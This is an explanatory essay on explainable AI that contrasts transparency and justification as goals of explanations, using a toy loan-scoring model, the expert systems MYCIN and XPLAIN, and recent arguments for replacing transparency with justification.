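# Transparency and Justification as Goals of Machine Learning Explanations, for Developers and End Users

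## Two purposes of an explanation and the people who need them

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Lenders use such systems to score credit applications, and doctors use them to help with diagnoses. The larger systems contain so many adjustable numbers that nobody can read them and tell why a given input led to a given output. Explainable AI (often XAI) is the research field that tries to explain why these systems produce the outputs they do.

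Whether an explanation is good depends on what someone wants it for. A person may want to know how the system reached its answer, which is the goal of transparency, or why the answer is a good one, which is the goal of justification. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) traces this distinction to the expert systems of the early 1980s. The distinction is easy to miss because one sentence can often pass for either kind of explanation. "This is a tumour, because of the bright patch here" might describe what a program computed, or it might describe what a radiologist would have pointed to, whatever the program computed.

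### Transparency and justification among five goals

The usual starting point is a list that Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt drew up in 2005 for case-based reasoning, a technique in which a program handles a new problem by finding similar old ones. *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt, 2008) restates the list, giving five goals that an explanation can serve. Transparency means explaining how the system reached its answer, and justification means explaining why the answer is good. Relevance means explaining why a question that comes up along the way matters. Conceptualisation means explaining the system's terms, and learning means teaching the user about the subject area.

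In *KLEOR*, Cummins and Bridge (2006) summarise the same list a little differently, saying that justification supports the answer and convinces the user that it is correct. Convincing users differs from giving them good grounds, because a justification can convince them of a wrong answer. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* gives the example of telling users that the system is based on input from the best physicians in the country, a justification that only convinces. It may help a hospital decide to adopt the system, but it doesn't help a doctor tell a good output from a bad one.

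Transparency and justification sometimes nearly coincide. CREEK, the program that Kofod-Petersen and colleagues describe, identifies the kind of situation under way on a hospital ward by matching it to situations on file. For transparency, it draws the links between the new situation and the old one, such as a nurse who appears in both and a similar time of day. For justification, the user can look up why 10:02 and 10:40 count as similar. CREEK rates them 95% alike, given that the times on file run from 09:50 to 16:10. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues call justification often preferable to transparency, because a trace of the reasoning alone may not give the user enough and can even do harm. In CREEK, preferring justification doesn't sacrifice transparency, because the rating that justifies the match is also a step in the program's computation.

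*Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017) surveys the field under the two headings in its title. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) adopts its definition that a justification explains why a decision is good, but does not necessarily aim to explain the actual decision-making process. A justification may cite the reasons the system used, but it doesn't have to. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) also distinguishes good reasons for a decision from the actual reasons for it, and adds that in XAI the two very often differ. Its plainest example is an "explainer" program whose only access to the model is the single prediction it is meant to explain.

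*Attentive Explanations* (2016) illustrates the difference between transparency and justification with a photograph that a network labels "skiing". An introspective explanation, which serves transparency, points to the region of the image the network focused on. A justification mentions the snowy hill and the skis. Anyone with the photograph could write the justification without seeing the network.

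"Transparency" and "justification" also have other uses, which cause a fair amount of confusion. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, use "justification" to mean the norms and values that guide an institution in deploying a system. Zhou and Joachims (2023) use it to mean a defence of whatever decision the decision-makers have already taken. Philosophers of knowledge speak of justifying a person's belief in an output, and *Beyond transparency* (2025) treats looking inside the algorithm as one way of doing that. "Transparency" often means disclosure about a system in general. According to *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), the European Union's AI Act uses this wider sense, and a definition that covers only the algorithm conflicts with it.

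### A refused loan

Take a lender whose model is much too simple for real use, but small enough for anyone to check the sums:

score = 1.0 × income − 1.2 × debt − 2.0 × postcode risk

The lender approves an application if it scores above 0. One applicant has an income of 0.5, a debt of 0.25 and a postcode risk of 1.0, on the lender's scales. Income adds 0.5 to the score, debt subtracts 0.3, and postcode risk subtracts 2.0. The total is −1.8, so the lender refuses the application. Setting the inputs to zero one at a time and recalculating the score shows which input led to the refusal.

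| Change to the application | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.8 | Refusal |
| Debt set to 0 | −1.5 | Refusal |
| Postcode risk set to 0 | +0.2 | Approval |

Clearing all the debt would not have got this person a loan, but a postcode risk below 0.1 would have. If all three inputs run from 0 to 1, nobody at that postcode can borrow, because even an applicant with the highest possible income and no debt would score −1.0.

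Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "Your debt is high." This is a reasonable justification, because lenders have good reason to worry about debt and this applicant has some. It is also partly accurate as a description of the model, since debt took 0.3 off the score. But debt did not decide the outcome. To be transparent, the lender would write, "Your postcode took 2.0 off your score, and without that we would have approved the loan."

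A developer, meaning a person who builds, tests, debugs or evaluates a system, learns almost nothing from the letter about debt, because debt should count against applicants and there is nothing to fix. The postcode account gives the developer something to investigate, since one weight can override everything else in the model. The 2.0 may be an error, or the model may have learned it from years when the lender turned down applicants from whole districts.

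The loan officer is an end user, a person who acts on the system's output. The officer can repeat "Your debt is high" to the applicant and defend it to a manager. This explanation also makes it easy to believe that the score reflects the applicant's finances, which it mostly doesn't. An officer who is told about the role of the postcode knows to look again at refusals where the applicant's income and debt are acceptable but the postcode counted against them.

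The letter misleads the applicant, who is the decision subject (the person about whom the system helps to decide). It suggests paying off the debt and applying again, but an applicant who did so would score −1.5 and be refused a second time. The postcode account offers no easy remedy, but it does give the applicant something to dispute. Freiesleben and König make a similar point about age. Nobody can become younger, so citing age doesn't help somebody get a different result next time, but age discrimination may be an excellent ground for contesting the decision. A postcode is nearly as hard to change for somebody who can't afford to move. So even a person set on telling the applicant the truth about the model has to know what the applicant wants to do with the explanation.

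More detail about the sums or the weight of 2.0 cannot settle whether a lender ought to use postcodes at all. Kolářová and Schmude argue that decision subjects need an answer to that question as well as an explanation of how the decision was calculated. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further and rank justifiability above transparency.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and post-hoc explanation

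The letter about debt lacks faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer (older texts say "fidelity"). *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) defines the term in nearly those words and distinguishes it from how easily a person can understand the explanation. In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) also requires a faithful explanation to convey a true understanding without hiding important details, much as a witness must tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth. "Your debt is high" is just about true, but it leaves out important details.

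Weller admits that the notion is hard to define and lists practical tests for it among the open problems. Freiesleben and König point out that because people want simple explanations of complicated models, no explanation will be faithful to every aspect of the model. The loan model can be explained completely in one line only because it is a toy example.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. A second applicant has an income of 0.2, a debt of 0.9 and a postcode risk of 0.05, and so scores 0.2 − 1.08 − 0.1 = −0.98. Without the debt, the score would be +0.1, an approval, so the same letter about high debt would be faithful if the lender sent it to this applicant. Someone who read only the two letters could not tell which one described what the model had done.

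Cummins and Bridge ran an experiment that measured only plausibility. Their program judges whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving by a weighted vote among the three most similar drinkers on file. A separate step then looks for a persuasive precedent, ideally a borderline one, such as someone of the same weight who had drunk less but was still over the limit. Thirty staff and students compared these precedents in pairs and chose the more convincing one. In one pairing, 27 of the 30 preferred a precedent from the new method to one from an older method. The experiment was a fair test of justification, which was Cummins and Bridge's goal. But the preferred precedent may not have been among the three cases that decided the verdict. Participants also saw only correct verdicts, so the experiment didn't test whether precedents for wrong verdicts would be just as convincing.

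Even a nearly empty explanation can convince people. Weller describes a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library copying machine. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in. When they said they were in a rush, 94% did, and when they gave the empty reason that they had "to make copies", 93% did. The favour was small, so it would be rash to conclude much from the study, but Weller reasonably worries that a company could give its users empty explanations simply to soothe them.

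Whether an explanation is faithful doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is right. Suppose the first applicant would have repaid the loan. Then the refusal was a mistake, but the explanation that cites the postcode is still faithful, because the postcode is why the model refused. Suppose instead that the applicant's existing repayments took up most of their monthly pay, and they would have defaulted on a new loan. Then the refusal was right and debt was the right reason for it, but the letter is still unfaithful, because the model based its decision on the postcode. The error will show up when the next person from that district applies with no debts. Weller cites an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in test pictures but may have been relying on the snow in the background. Good test results would have hidden this problem, but an explanation faithful to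 the model exposed it. Weller remarks that comparing the explanation with what a human finds relevant in the image doesn't help for that purpose.

A post-hoc explanation is produced after the answer, by a separate method or a further step. The loan model needs none, because its three terms can be read directly. For a deep neural network, a model with many layers of artificial neurons, developers often use feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its influence on the output. LIME, a popular tool for this, tries many small variations on the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The scores come from that formula, which only approximates the model. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, warn that the resulting pictures look much like those from methods that do use a network's internal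 states, and want developers to tell users which kind they are seeing.

The term "post-hoc" therefore describes where an explanation came from, not which goal it serves or whether it is any good. It applies both to a carefully computed attribution score and to a clerk's afterthought about debt.

### Who wants an explanation, and who gains from it

Weller lists eight types of transparency, using the word broadly to include purposes that have little to do with understanding a computation. In this list, a deployer is whoever owns and releases the system.

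1. A developer wants to see how the system works, so as to debug or improve it.
2. A user wants a general sense of what it does and why, so as to predict it in unfamiliar circumstances and build up trust.
3. Society at large wants to become comfortable with its strengths and limitations.
4. A user wants to know why it gave one particular output, so as to check it and perhaps challenge it. Credit approval is Weller's own example.
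5. An expert, perhaps a regulator, wants to follow a decision step by step, above all when something has gone wrong.
6. Somebody wants to monitor the system and test it against safety standards.
7. A deployer wants users to feel comfortable with an output, so that they keep using the system.
8. A deployer wants to lead users to some action, such as a purchase.

The two types that concern deployers differ from the other six. To deal with them, Weller distinguishes the audience of an explanation, the people it is meant for, from its beneficiary, the party that gains from it. When a shop explains a recommendation so that the customer will click, the customer is the audience and the shop is the beneficiary. Weller regards the other six types as broadly good for society, provided that the explanations are faithful. Faithfulness doesn't fully protect the audience, though, because a deployer can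 choose from many faithful explanations the one that suits it, as a lender does when it tells an applicant only that "your debt lowered your score by 0.3".

The audience for an explanation can also differ from its beneficiary in a way that helps the end user. If a developer reads the postcode account and corrects the weight, the next applicant from that district is assessed fairly without having read any explanation. So even a borrower who can't follow a technical account may have a large stake in somebody else being able to follow it. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, write that understanding how a system produced its answer may both foster trust and help people diagnose problems and repair the system.

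Other papers match each purpose more neatly to an audience. Lillehaug, Roth-Berghofer and Kofod-Petersen, in *myEACBR*, write that transparency is typically for experts and justification typically for non-experts. They are thinking of traces of logical axioms, which are fine for debugging but no use to a novice. Preece and colleagues borrow two terms from software engineering, verification (checking whether the system was built right) and validation (checking whether the right system was built). They suggest that developers and AI theorists care more about verification and so favour explanations drawn from a model's inner workings, while users and ethicists care more about validation and tend to value post-hoc explanations. Preece and colleagues acknowledge that they risk overgeneralising, and their division doesn't fit the loan applicant, who needs to know about the postcode's role in the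 model's inner workings to contest the refusal.

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) give a finer breakdown in *Interpretable to Whom?*, identifying six roles that a person or organisation can have in relation to a machine learning system. One of their worked scenarios involves a loan.

| Role | In the loan scenario | What they want from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender's own developers, or an outside firm | To understand the system well enough to improve it |
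| Operator | Customer-facing staff | To enter the right data and pass on useful information |
| Executor | Senior staff who set the lending policy | To make good decisions |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | To know why, and to challenge or change the result |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicants whose records trained the model | To know how the system uses their data |
| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | To audit the system or investigate a past decision |

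Tomsett and colleagues use "transparency" for disclosure about a system's workings and training data, and "explainability" for information about the cause of a particular output. Sørmo's transparency goal covers explainability and some of what they call transparency. On their account, creators and examiners need both, while an executor who never touches the system will probably get little from disclosure about its internals. An examiner who asks a year later why the lender refused someone also needs an explanation identical to the one the system gave at the time, so the lender has to store explanations or be able to regenerate them exactly.

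The roles also have conflicting interests. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender fears that applicants who know this will game the system. With the toy model, applicants would easily see that they could do this by giving a relative's address.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to deriving needs from roles because a role conflates what people know with what they are trying to do. A doctor and a patient both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but they need quite different explanations. Both also count as executors in Tomsett's scheme, since the doctor chooses what to prescribe and the patient chooses whether to accept it. Needs also change with experience, and someone who has worked with a model for a year no longer asks a beginner's questions.

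Suresh and colleagues therefore describe people along separate lines. One is knowledge, which may be formal (theory out of textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and may concern machine learning, the subject area of the data, or the wider social setting. Another is what people need. Here they list seven objectives:

- debugging or improving a model
- checking that it complies with standards
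- working out how to act on an output
- justifying such an action to others
- finding out how one's data is being used
- learning about the subject area
- contesting a decision

None of the seven is limited to people in one job. Lawyers and activists contest decisions on behalf of other people, and members of the public can help to debug a model. *Explanation Goals* (Rohlfing, Singh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the parties to an explanation can negotiate its goal, which would make the goal depend even less on a person's job.

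The objection seems right, though job titles are still of some use as a first guess. Suresh and colleagues map their objectives onto the stages of a system's life, placing debugging in development and contesting downstream, among the people whom the decisions affect. A list of roles would have put them in roughly the same places. The guess fails in cases like their example of a loan model. They argue that an explanation of such a model is incomplete if it covers the components and the training data but leaves out redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. The developer who can read the weight of 2.0 may never have heard of redlining in that town, while an applicant who grew up there might recognise it at once if shown the number.

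## What the builders of expert systems found

A loan-scoring formula can subtract points for debt without containing any reason why debt should matter. People who built medical advice programs in the 1970s found that their programs didn't contain the reasons for the rules either, even though they had written every rule themselves.

Expert systems give advice in a narrow field by applying rules that specialists have supplied. The best known is MYCIN, built at Stanford to help doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose antibiotics.

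### How MYCIN read back its rules

A typical MYCIN rule is that if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and spherical, it is probably *Neisseria*. The rule includes a number, 0.8, that represents how strongly the conclusion follows when the conditions are certain.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN chains such rules together. The program starts from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and collects the rules that could settle it. If a rule's condition hasn't been established yet, it becomes a new goal with its own rules. When no rule can settle a goal, the program prompts the doctor for the answer. As it runs, it builds a "history tree" of goals and rules that records which rules succeeded and why the others failed.

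The commands WHY and HOW let the doctor move around this tree. In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints Rule 037, separating the conditions it has established from those it has yet to check.

| Part of Rule 037 | Content |
|---|---|
| Already established | The organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen |
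| Still needed | The patient did not catch the infection in hospital |
| Conclusion | Strong evidence (0.8) for the family Enterobacteriaceae, weak evidence (0.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* |

If the doctor asks WHY a second time, MYCIN moves up the tree and explains that Rule 003 uses the organism's family to identify it. The HOW command moves down the tree to show where a conclusion or fact came from. When the doctor asks how MYCIN determined the organism's response to oxygen, the program cites Rule 027, which gave a certainty of 0.8 that the organism can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 that it can't tolerate it. When the doctor asks the same about the stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

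If a laboratory later shows that the organism can't grow in air, a developer can use the HOW command to trace the error directly to Rule 027 and leave Rules 037 and 003 alone.

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's own history, Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At weekly meetings, his colleagues noticed that an English version would give doctors a partial justification of the program's question. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* describes how his program TEIRESIAS also guided a person through debugging, using built-in knowledge of the control structure to track down the error. The team's history reports that both programmers and medical experts found explanations valuable for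 debugging. This evidence comes from the system's builders and includes no count of faults found, but the builders also did the debugging.

### The reasons missing from the rules

The phrase "partial justification" turned out to be an overstatement. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls joining the project in January 1975 and writing an essay that April on why one short rule was so hard to understand. The rule bars MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under 8.

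His full analysis appeared in 1983. By then he had tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON, and had been surprised at how little WHY and HOW could do for a student. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited reprint of the 1983 article, spells out the reasoning behind the tetracycline rule:

1. The drug settles in a child's growing bones.
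2. The child's permanent teeth turn dark.
3. Dark teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. So the doctor should not give the drug.

MYCIN contains none of the steps in between, only a test of the patient's age and an instruction. A trace that reports the test and the instruction is perfectly faithful, because the program did nothing else, but no improvement to the trace could have supplied the explanation about teeth.

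The omission matters in unusual cases. Clancey points out that if the infection might kill the child, a doctor may have to prescribe the drug anyway and accept stained teeth. Only somebody who knows the reason for the rule can see that this is a case for breaking it.

When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they followed every day, the doctors very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. The steps behind a rule are the same for nearly every patient, so doctors don't need to go through them each time, and MYCIN performed well without them. Clancey also doubted that rewriting the rules around causes would improve diagnosis, because many causal steps, such as the route a bacterium took through the body, can't be observed. Doctors infer these steps from the diagnosis rather than using them to reach it.

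MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so sometimes there was no medical reason for the order. For example, alcoholism came up before steroids because 535, the number of the alcoholism rule, is lower than 543, the number of the steroid rule. Telling a student this would be fully transparent, but it would not justify the order.

Clancey also gives an example of a good rule with a satisfying but false justification. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but the sign is real and the story still helps people remember it.

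Later reviewers mostly accepted Clancey's diagnosis. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, sums it up as "shallow rules give shallow explanations". Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, gives one reason the problem affected developers less than users. A trace shows rules applied to one patient, and a reader can learn something general from it only by already knowing a lot about the rules, as the engineer who maintains them does but the typical user doesn't.

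### XPLAIN and the record of a program's design

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) addressed the same problem in an existing program, the Digitalis Advisor. The program gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not far above its useful one, and explained itself by translating its own code into English. When a doctor asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, it replied that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This reply didn't explain what calcium has to do with a heart drug. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

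In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how the program had calculated something. Others asked for a justification, such as why it recommended a temporary cut in the dose (surgery was coming up, which can increase sensitivity to the drug). A few didn't understand the program's own questions. The trials were informal and not formally analyzed, but they show that medically trained people asked about both method and justification without prompting. Translating the program's code into English could answer only the questions about method.

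His solution was to have a computer write the advice program and keep a record of how it did so. The part of XPLAIN that does this, the Writer, draws on two stores of knowledge. The domain model holds facts, mostly about what causes what. The domain principles hold methods, stated in general terms. The check on calcium comes about like this:

1. The Writer starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
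2. It finds a principle for anticipating the toxicity of any drug. If some finding in the patient can cause a dangerous change, and more of the drug can cause the same change, then the program should reduce the dose when the finding is present.
3. It searches the domain model for findings that fit. High calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm. Digitalis does the same, so high calcium fits. Low potassium fits for the same reason.
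4. It fills in the principle once for each finding, which produces specific steps such as "if calcium is high, reduce the dose".
5. It works out what to do about a patient with both findings. It lets the program make both reductions only after checking that neither finding causes the other and that their effects add up.
6. It saves the whole tree of goals, along with the facts that matched at each point. Swartout calls this tree the refinement structure.

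When a doctor types "why?", a separate part of XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree and states the matching principle and facts in English. The program can still report what it did, so the doctor can get both kinds of answer about the same patient.

| Question | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How did the program decide that calcium was high? | The level was 13 and the threshold is 11 | Trace of the run |
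| How did it reduce the dose? | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | Trace of the run |
| Why does high calcium call for a lower dose? | Both calcium and digitalis push the heart towards the same dangerous rhythm | Record of the program's design |

The answer in the last row is an unusual kind of justification because it is also faithful to the program's design. The Writer derived the step from those facts, and without them in the domain model the step would not exist. The answer is not faithful to the run, however. While advising on a patient, the finished program compares 13 with 11 and multiplies, without using the heart's rhythm. The record also has gaps, since Swartout's examples give a medical reason for reducing the dose but none for reducing it by a fifth.

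This clearly shows that a trace and a justification need different knowledge. The old Advisor couldn't give the medical reasons for what it did because it worked without them. XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of the Advisor and was able to include those reasons in its explanations, which Swartout credits more to the stored knowledge than to sophisticated English generation.

XPLAIN also adapted its explanations to the audience. Swartout tagged the steps needed only for the computer's bookkeeping, and the program left them out of explanations for doctors. With the filter off, the answer to one question about an abnormal heart rhythm describes setting a variable to 1 or 0. He remarks that someone maintaining the program might want to know this, but a medical audience certainly would not.

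Justifications were useful to developers as well as doctors, because writing them down exposed a mistake in the old Advisor. The program counted myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, among the conditions that make a patient more sensitive to digitalis. Its trace showed this step accurately, including the reduction factor of 0.67, but gave no hint that the step was wrong. When Swartout tried to derive the step from principles, myxedema failed the check that its effects add to those of the other conditions. He went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so that the drug builds up. Myxedema therefore belonged in a different part of the program.

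That is one case, reported by the person who built the system. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) pursues the same idea more systematically. It combines the trace of a failed run with recorded justifications so that a program can identify which items in the knowledge base caused the failure without relying on the user to explain it.

A recorded justification is still only as reliable as the facts behind it. If somebody enters a false causal link in the domain model, the Writer will derive a bad step from it, and the explanation will be wrong even though it is fluent and faithful to the design. In the 1970s, Clancey's group thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. By 1993, Clancey was calling such justifications post-hoc design rationales, which help people interpret and improve a rule later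 but don't prove it correct.

### Explainable Expert Systems and fidelity

Swartout and his colleagues at the University of Southern California developed the approach into Explainable Expert Systems, a general framework for building expert systems. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) puts fidelity, or faithfulness, first among its requirements, and applies it to the system's knowledge as well as its reasoning. Moore and Paris conclude that the program must generate its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. Explanations written in advance are not enough, because the program will eventually change and nobody can make sure that they still match it.

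Their standard example is a program that suggests improvements to Lisp code, such as replacing the command *setq* with *setf*. A conventional expert system would have contained that replacement as a rule. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris shows how the framework derives it instead. The program starts with the goal of making the code easier to maintain. It finds no method for that goal as worded, so it uses its definitions to reword the goal as replacing commands with ones that have a more general use. The replacement qualifies because *setq* can assign a value only to a simple variable, while *setf* can also assign one to many other storage locations. The program saves each rewording in a design history.

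If the user asks why, the program answers that the change makes the code easier to maintain. If the user asks why again, the program takes the question to be about its last statement and explains how the two commands differ, whereas MYCIN would move up to a broader goal. Paris admits in a footnote that some readers will disagree that *setf* makes code easier to maintain, and argues that this is why they need to see the rationale. Programmers can reject the argument from generality once they see it.

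The framework treats persuading users as part of informing them. One explicit goal in its text planner is that the user "is persuaded" to make the change, and the planner searches for facts that will appeal to what the user wants. The fidelity requirement restricts it to facts in the system's own knowledge. Paris writes that the explanations are therefore guaranteed to be accurate. This is true in the sense that the text comes from the system's knowledge, but the planner still selects which facts to leave out.

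Developers also benefited, at least in theory. They could correct a fact or principle in one place and have the Writer derive the program again, instead of searching dozens of rules for the ones affected.

It is hard to say how much this work helped anyone. The group built demonstration-size systems, including one for faults in computer networks and one for cardiac intensive care, and Moore and Paris report reusing many of the same strategies for justifying actions across subjects, so the method worked for more than digitalis. But the main evidence that the explanations were better is the builders' own judgment of the printed output. Finding out whether a justification changes what a user believes or does takes an experiment, such as the one Ye and Johnson later ran.

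### Explanations built by separate reasoning

Wick and Thompson (1992) argue in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that existing explanations suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than its end users, because they are little more than traces of detailed steps. This complaint is much like Gilbert's. Their remedy moves away from fidelity to the system's reasoning. A separate problem-solving process constructs the explanation, largely apart from the reasoning that produced the answer. In a 1989 version, the explainer had to be able to solve the original problem itself.

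There is a decent case for letting an explainer reason separately from the program it explains. Clancey noticed that doctors do something similar when they reach a diagnosis through loose associations and then use a causal story to check that everything fits, for instance that bacteria in the blood of a patient with pneumonia must have come from the lungs. If the doctor can't find such a story, the diagnosis may be wrong. Swartout wanted XPLAIN to tell "white lies" like those teachers tell. It might first describe an older, simpler version of the program, which cut the dose by a fixed percentage below a threshold, and then explain that the current version uses a sliding scale. However, his simplified explanations would still be connected to how the program works, while those from an explainer that reasons separately might not be.

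Suppose a typing error changes the 8 in the tetracycline rule to 80, and MYCIN refuses the drug to a patient of 40. A trace prints "under 80", and any developer who reads it will spot the mistake. An explainer that looks independently for a good medical reason to withhold tetracycline may well find one, since the drug can make skin burn easily in sunlight. The doctor gets a true and sensible reason, but the error stays in the program. The less closely an explainer has to follow the system's original reasoning, the better it can explain an answer that the system reached by mistake.

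All of these projects had written rules or principles to work from. Nobody derives the weights of a neural network from stated principles, so there is no design history to consult when a user asks why. Swartout considered a milder form of this problem, working backwards from an existing program's code to the principles behind it. He expected this to need as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN did, and to produce ambiguous results because the analysis would have to guess at the principles. A program written by hand at least had a programmer who had reasons, while a trained weight may have no more of a medical reason behind it than the order of MYCIN's rules did.

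## Arguments over whether justification can replace transparency

If a trained weight has no reason behind it, there may be little point in reporting it to anybody. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) defend a strong version of this view. They argue that people want transparency for four goals (fair procedures, planning, challenging decisions, and trust) and that justification serves each at least as well. They conclude that a system that can justify its answers need not be transparent, and they want laws such as the EU's AI Act to require justification instead.

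### Motivating and normative reasons

The argument starts from an old distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anyone. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood at a donation van visiting his university because the service will test it and tell him the result. That reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting any patient at risk.

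A model has no motives, so the closest thing it has to a motivating reason is whatever in the computation produced the output, such as the postcode in the refused loan application. The goal of transparency is to reveal reasons of this kind, while the goal of justification is to give normative reasons.

Babic and colleagues think that post-hoc tools such as LIME are meant to give motivating reasons but fail to do so. LIME's linear formula holds only near one applicant, so two applicants refused by the same model get explanations with different weights. The formula doesn't give normative reasons either, because fitting it doesn't track moral considerations. Babic and colleagues still favour simple, readable models where these work well enough, but otherwise they would rather ask the people in charge for good normative reasons.

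They compare this to an American appeal court. The appeal judge reads the trial judge's written opinion and asks whether its reasons are sound, without investigating whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, simply tends to believe the police. The analogy is good, but Babic and colleagues point out a weakness in a footnote. Evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant even if the written opinion were flawless. Courts can ignore motives on most appeals because bribery is rare and someone else looks for it.

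### Justifiable AI

Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a system called Justifiable AI. A black-box model makes a recommendation, and a second model, trained in the subject matter and some moral philosophy, produces an argument that the recommendation is correct. A person reads both and decides. The argument need not match anything the first model computed. Muralidharan and Savulescu add that language models with written reasoning arguably work this way already. Babic and colleagues, including Savulescu, would object to the second model. They hold that people should generally write justifications themselves, because no collection of facts can settle which values should take priority.

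The main example is Dave, a patient with late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years but would take away his appetite and blister his mouth. Dave comes from a culture built around food and sees little point in living without it. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy because most patients accept those side effects. The system recommends palliative care, based partly on Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with several factors relevant to his case.

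A transparent system would disclose the ethnicity, which wouldn't show Susan what she had overlooked and might lead Dave to reject good advice. An argument that mentioned food would show her directly. Muralidharan and Savulescu think this is usual, because models mostly work from proxies (things that correlate with whatever makes a decision right), and a faithful account of the model mostly lists the proxies.

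This is a serious problem for anyone who expects transparency to help a doctor with an individual patient. But the example assumes that the recommendation is right. The next patient of the same ethnicity may care little about food and badly want the extra years. If the model recommends palliative care again, the second model will search for another argument, but the patient's ethnicity is the detail that would have warned Susan.

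### The four goals

Procedural fairness means treating similar cases alike. Justifiable AI could hide a failure to do this, as Muralidharan and Savulescu themselves acknowledge. In their example, Sam, who is black, has a credit score of 680. The bank's model refuses him, and the second model's explanation is that his score is below 720. The bank's model typically refuses otherwise similar white applicants only if their scores are below about 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everybody, so a banker who sees one case at a time agrees with every decision.

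Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that an explanation of one decision wouldn't expose the bias either. Exposing it requires comparing many decisions, and an audit of the stated justifications would find both the 720 and the 660. They also deny that finding race in a model shows the procedure to be unfair. Past injustice has left black Americans with less wealth and lower-yield investments, so race, or a proxy for it, will improve even an honest estimate of who will repay. They accept that the resulting loans may be unfair in substance, but deny that the procedure is unfair.

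Their last reply is that the banker's procedure is the one that matters. Shyam, who is Indian, also scores 680, and the bank refuses him under a threshold of 700 that it applies consistently. Suppose it later emerges that the model used 710 for Indian applicants, but by luck none of them scored between 700 and 710. The banker made the decisions she would have made anyway, for the same reasons, so they argue that the procedure was fair.

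Auditing the justifications works for Sam because every letter cites the same number. When a model has more inputs, the letters can cite different reasons. In the toy lender's worst district, where nobody can borrow, one letter could cite debt and the next a modest income. Every letter would be true and none would contradict another, so an auditor who read only the letters would conclude only that the lender is strict. To discover that the postcode led to the refusals, the auditor has to compare refused applicants with approved ones who have the same finances, or change a postcode and run the model again. Muralidharan and Savulescu can allow this, since nobody has to look inside the model. But the auditor is then finding out which input led to the refusals, which is a fact about how the system reached its answers.

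On planning, they point out that knowing how the model works may be useless to the person it judges. Sam can't stop being black, but he can look after his credit record and keep a job, and a banker with Justifiable AI will see that there is no good argument for refusing him if he does. They concede that a justification may give wrong advice about how to change the model's output, but reply that the output affects Sam only through the banker's decision. The argument therefore depends on a banker who overrules the model when its reasons are poor. In the toy example, the applicant who clears the debt may still get the loan if a loan officer properly checks the second refusal. If the score takes effect unchecked, the advice to pay off the debt was wrong.

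The claim about challenging decisions is the boldest of the four. Muralidharan and Savulescu write that how a system reached its output has no bearing on whether the decision meets the right standards. Dave therefore has no grounds to complain about the use of his ethnicity, and Sam has grounds only because the bank's stated standards are inconsistent.

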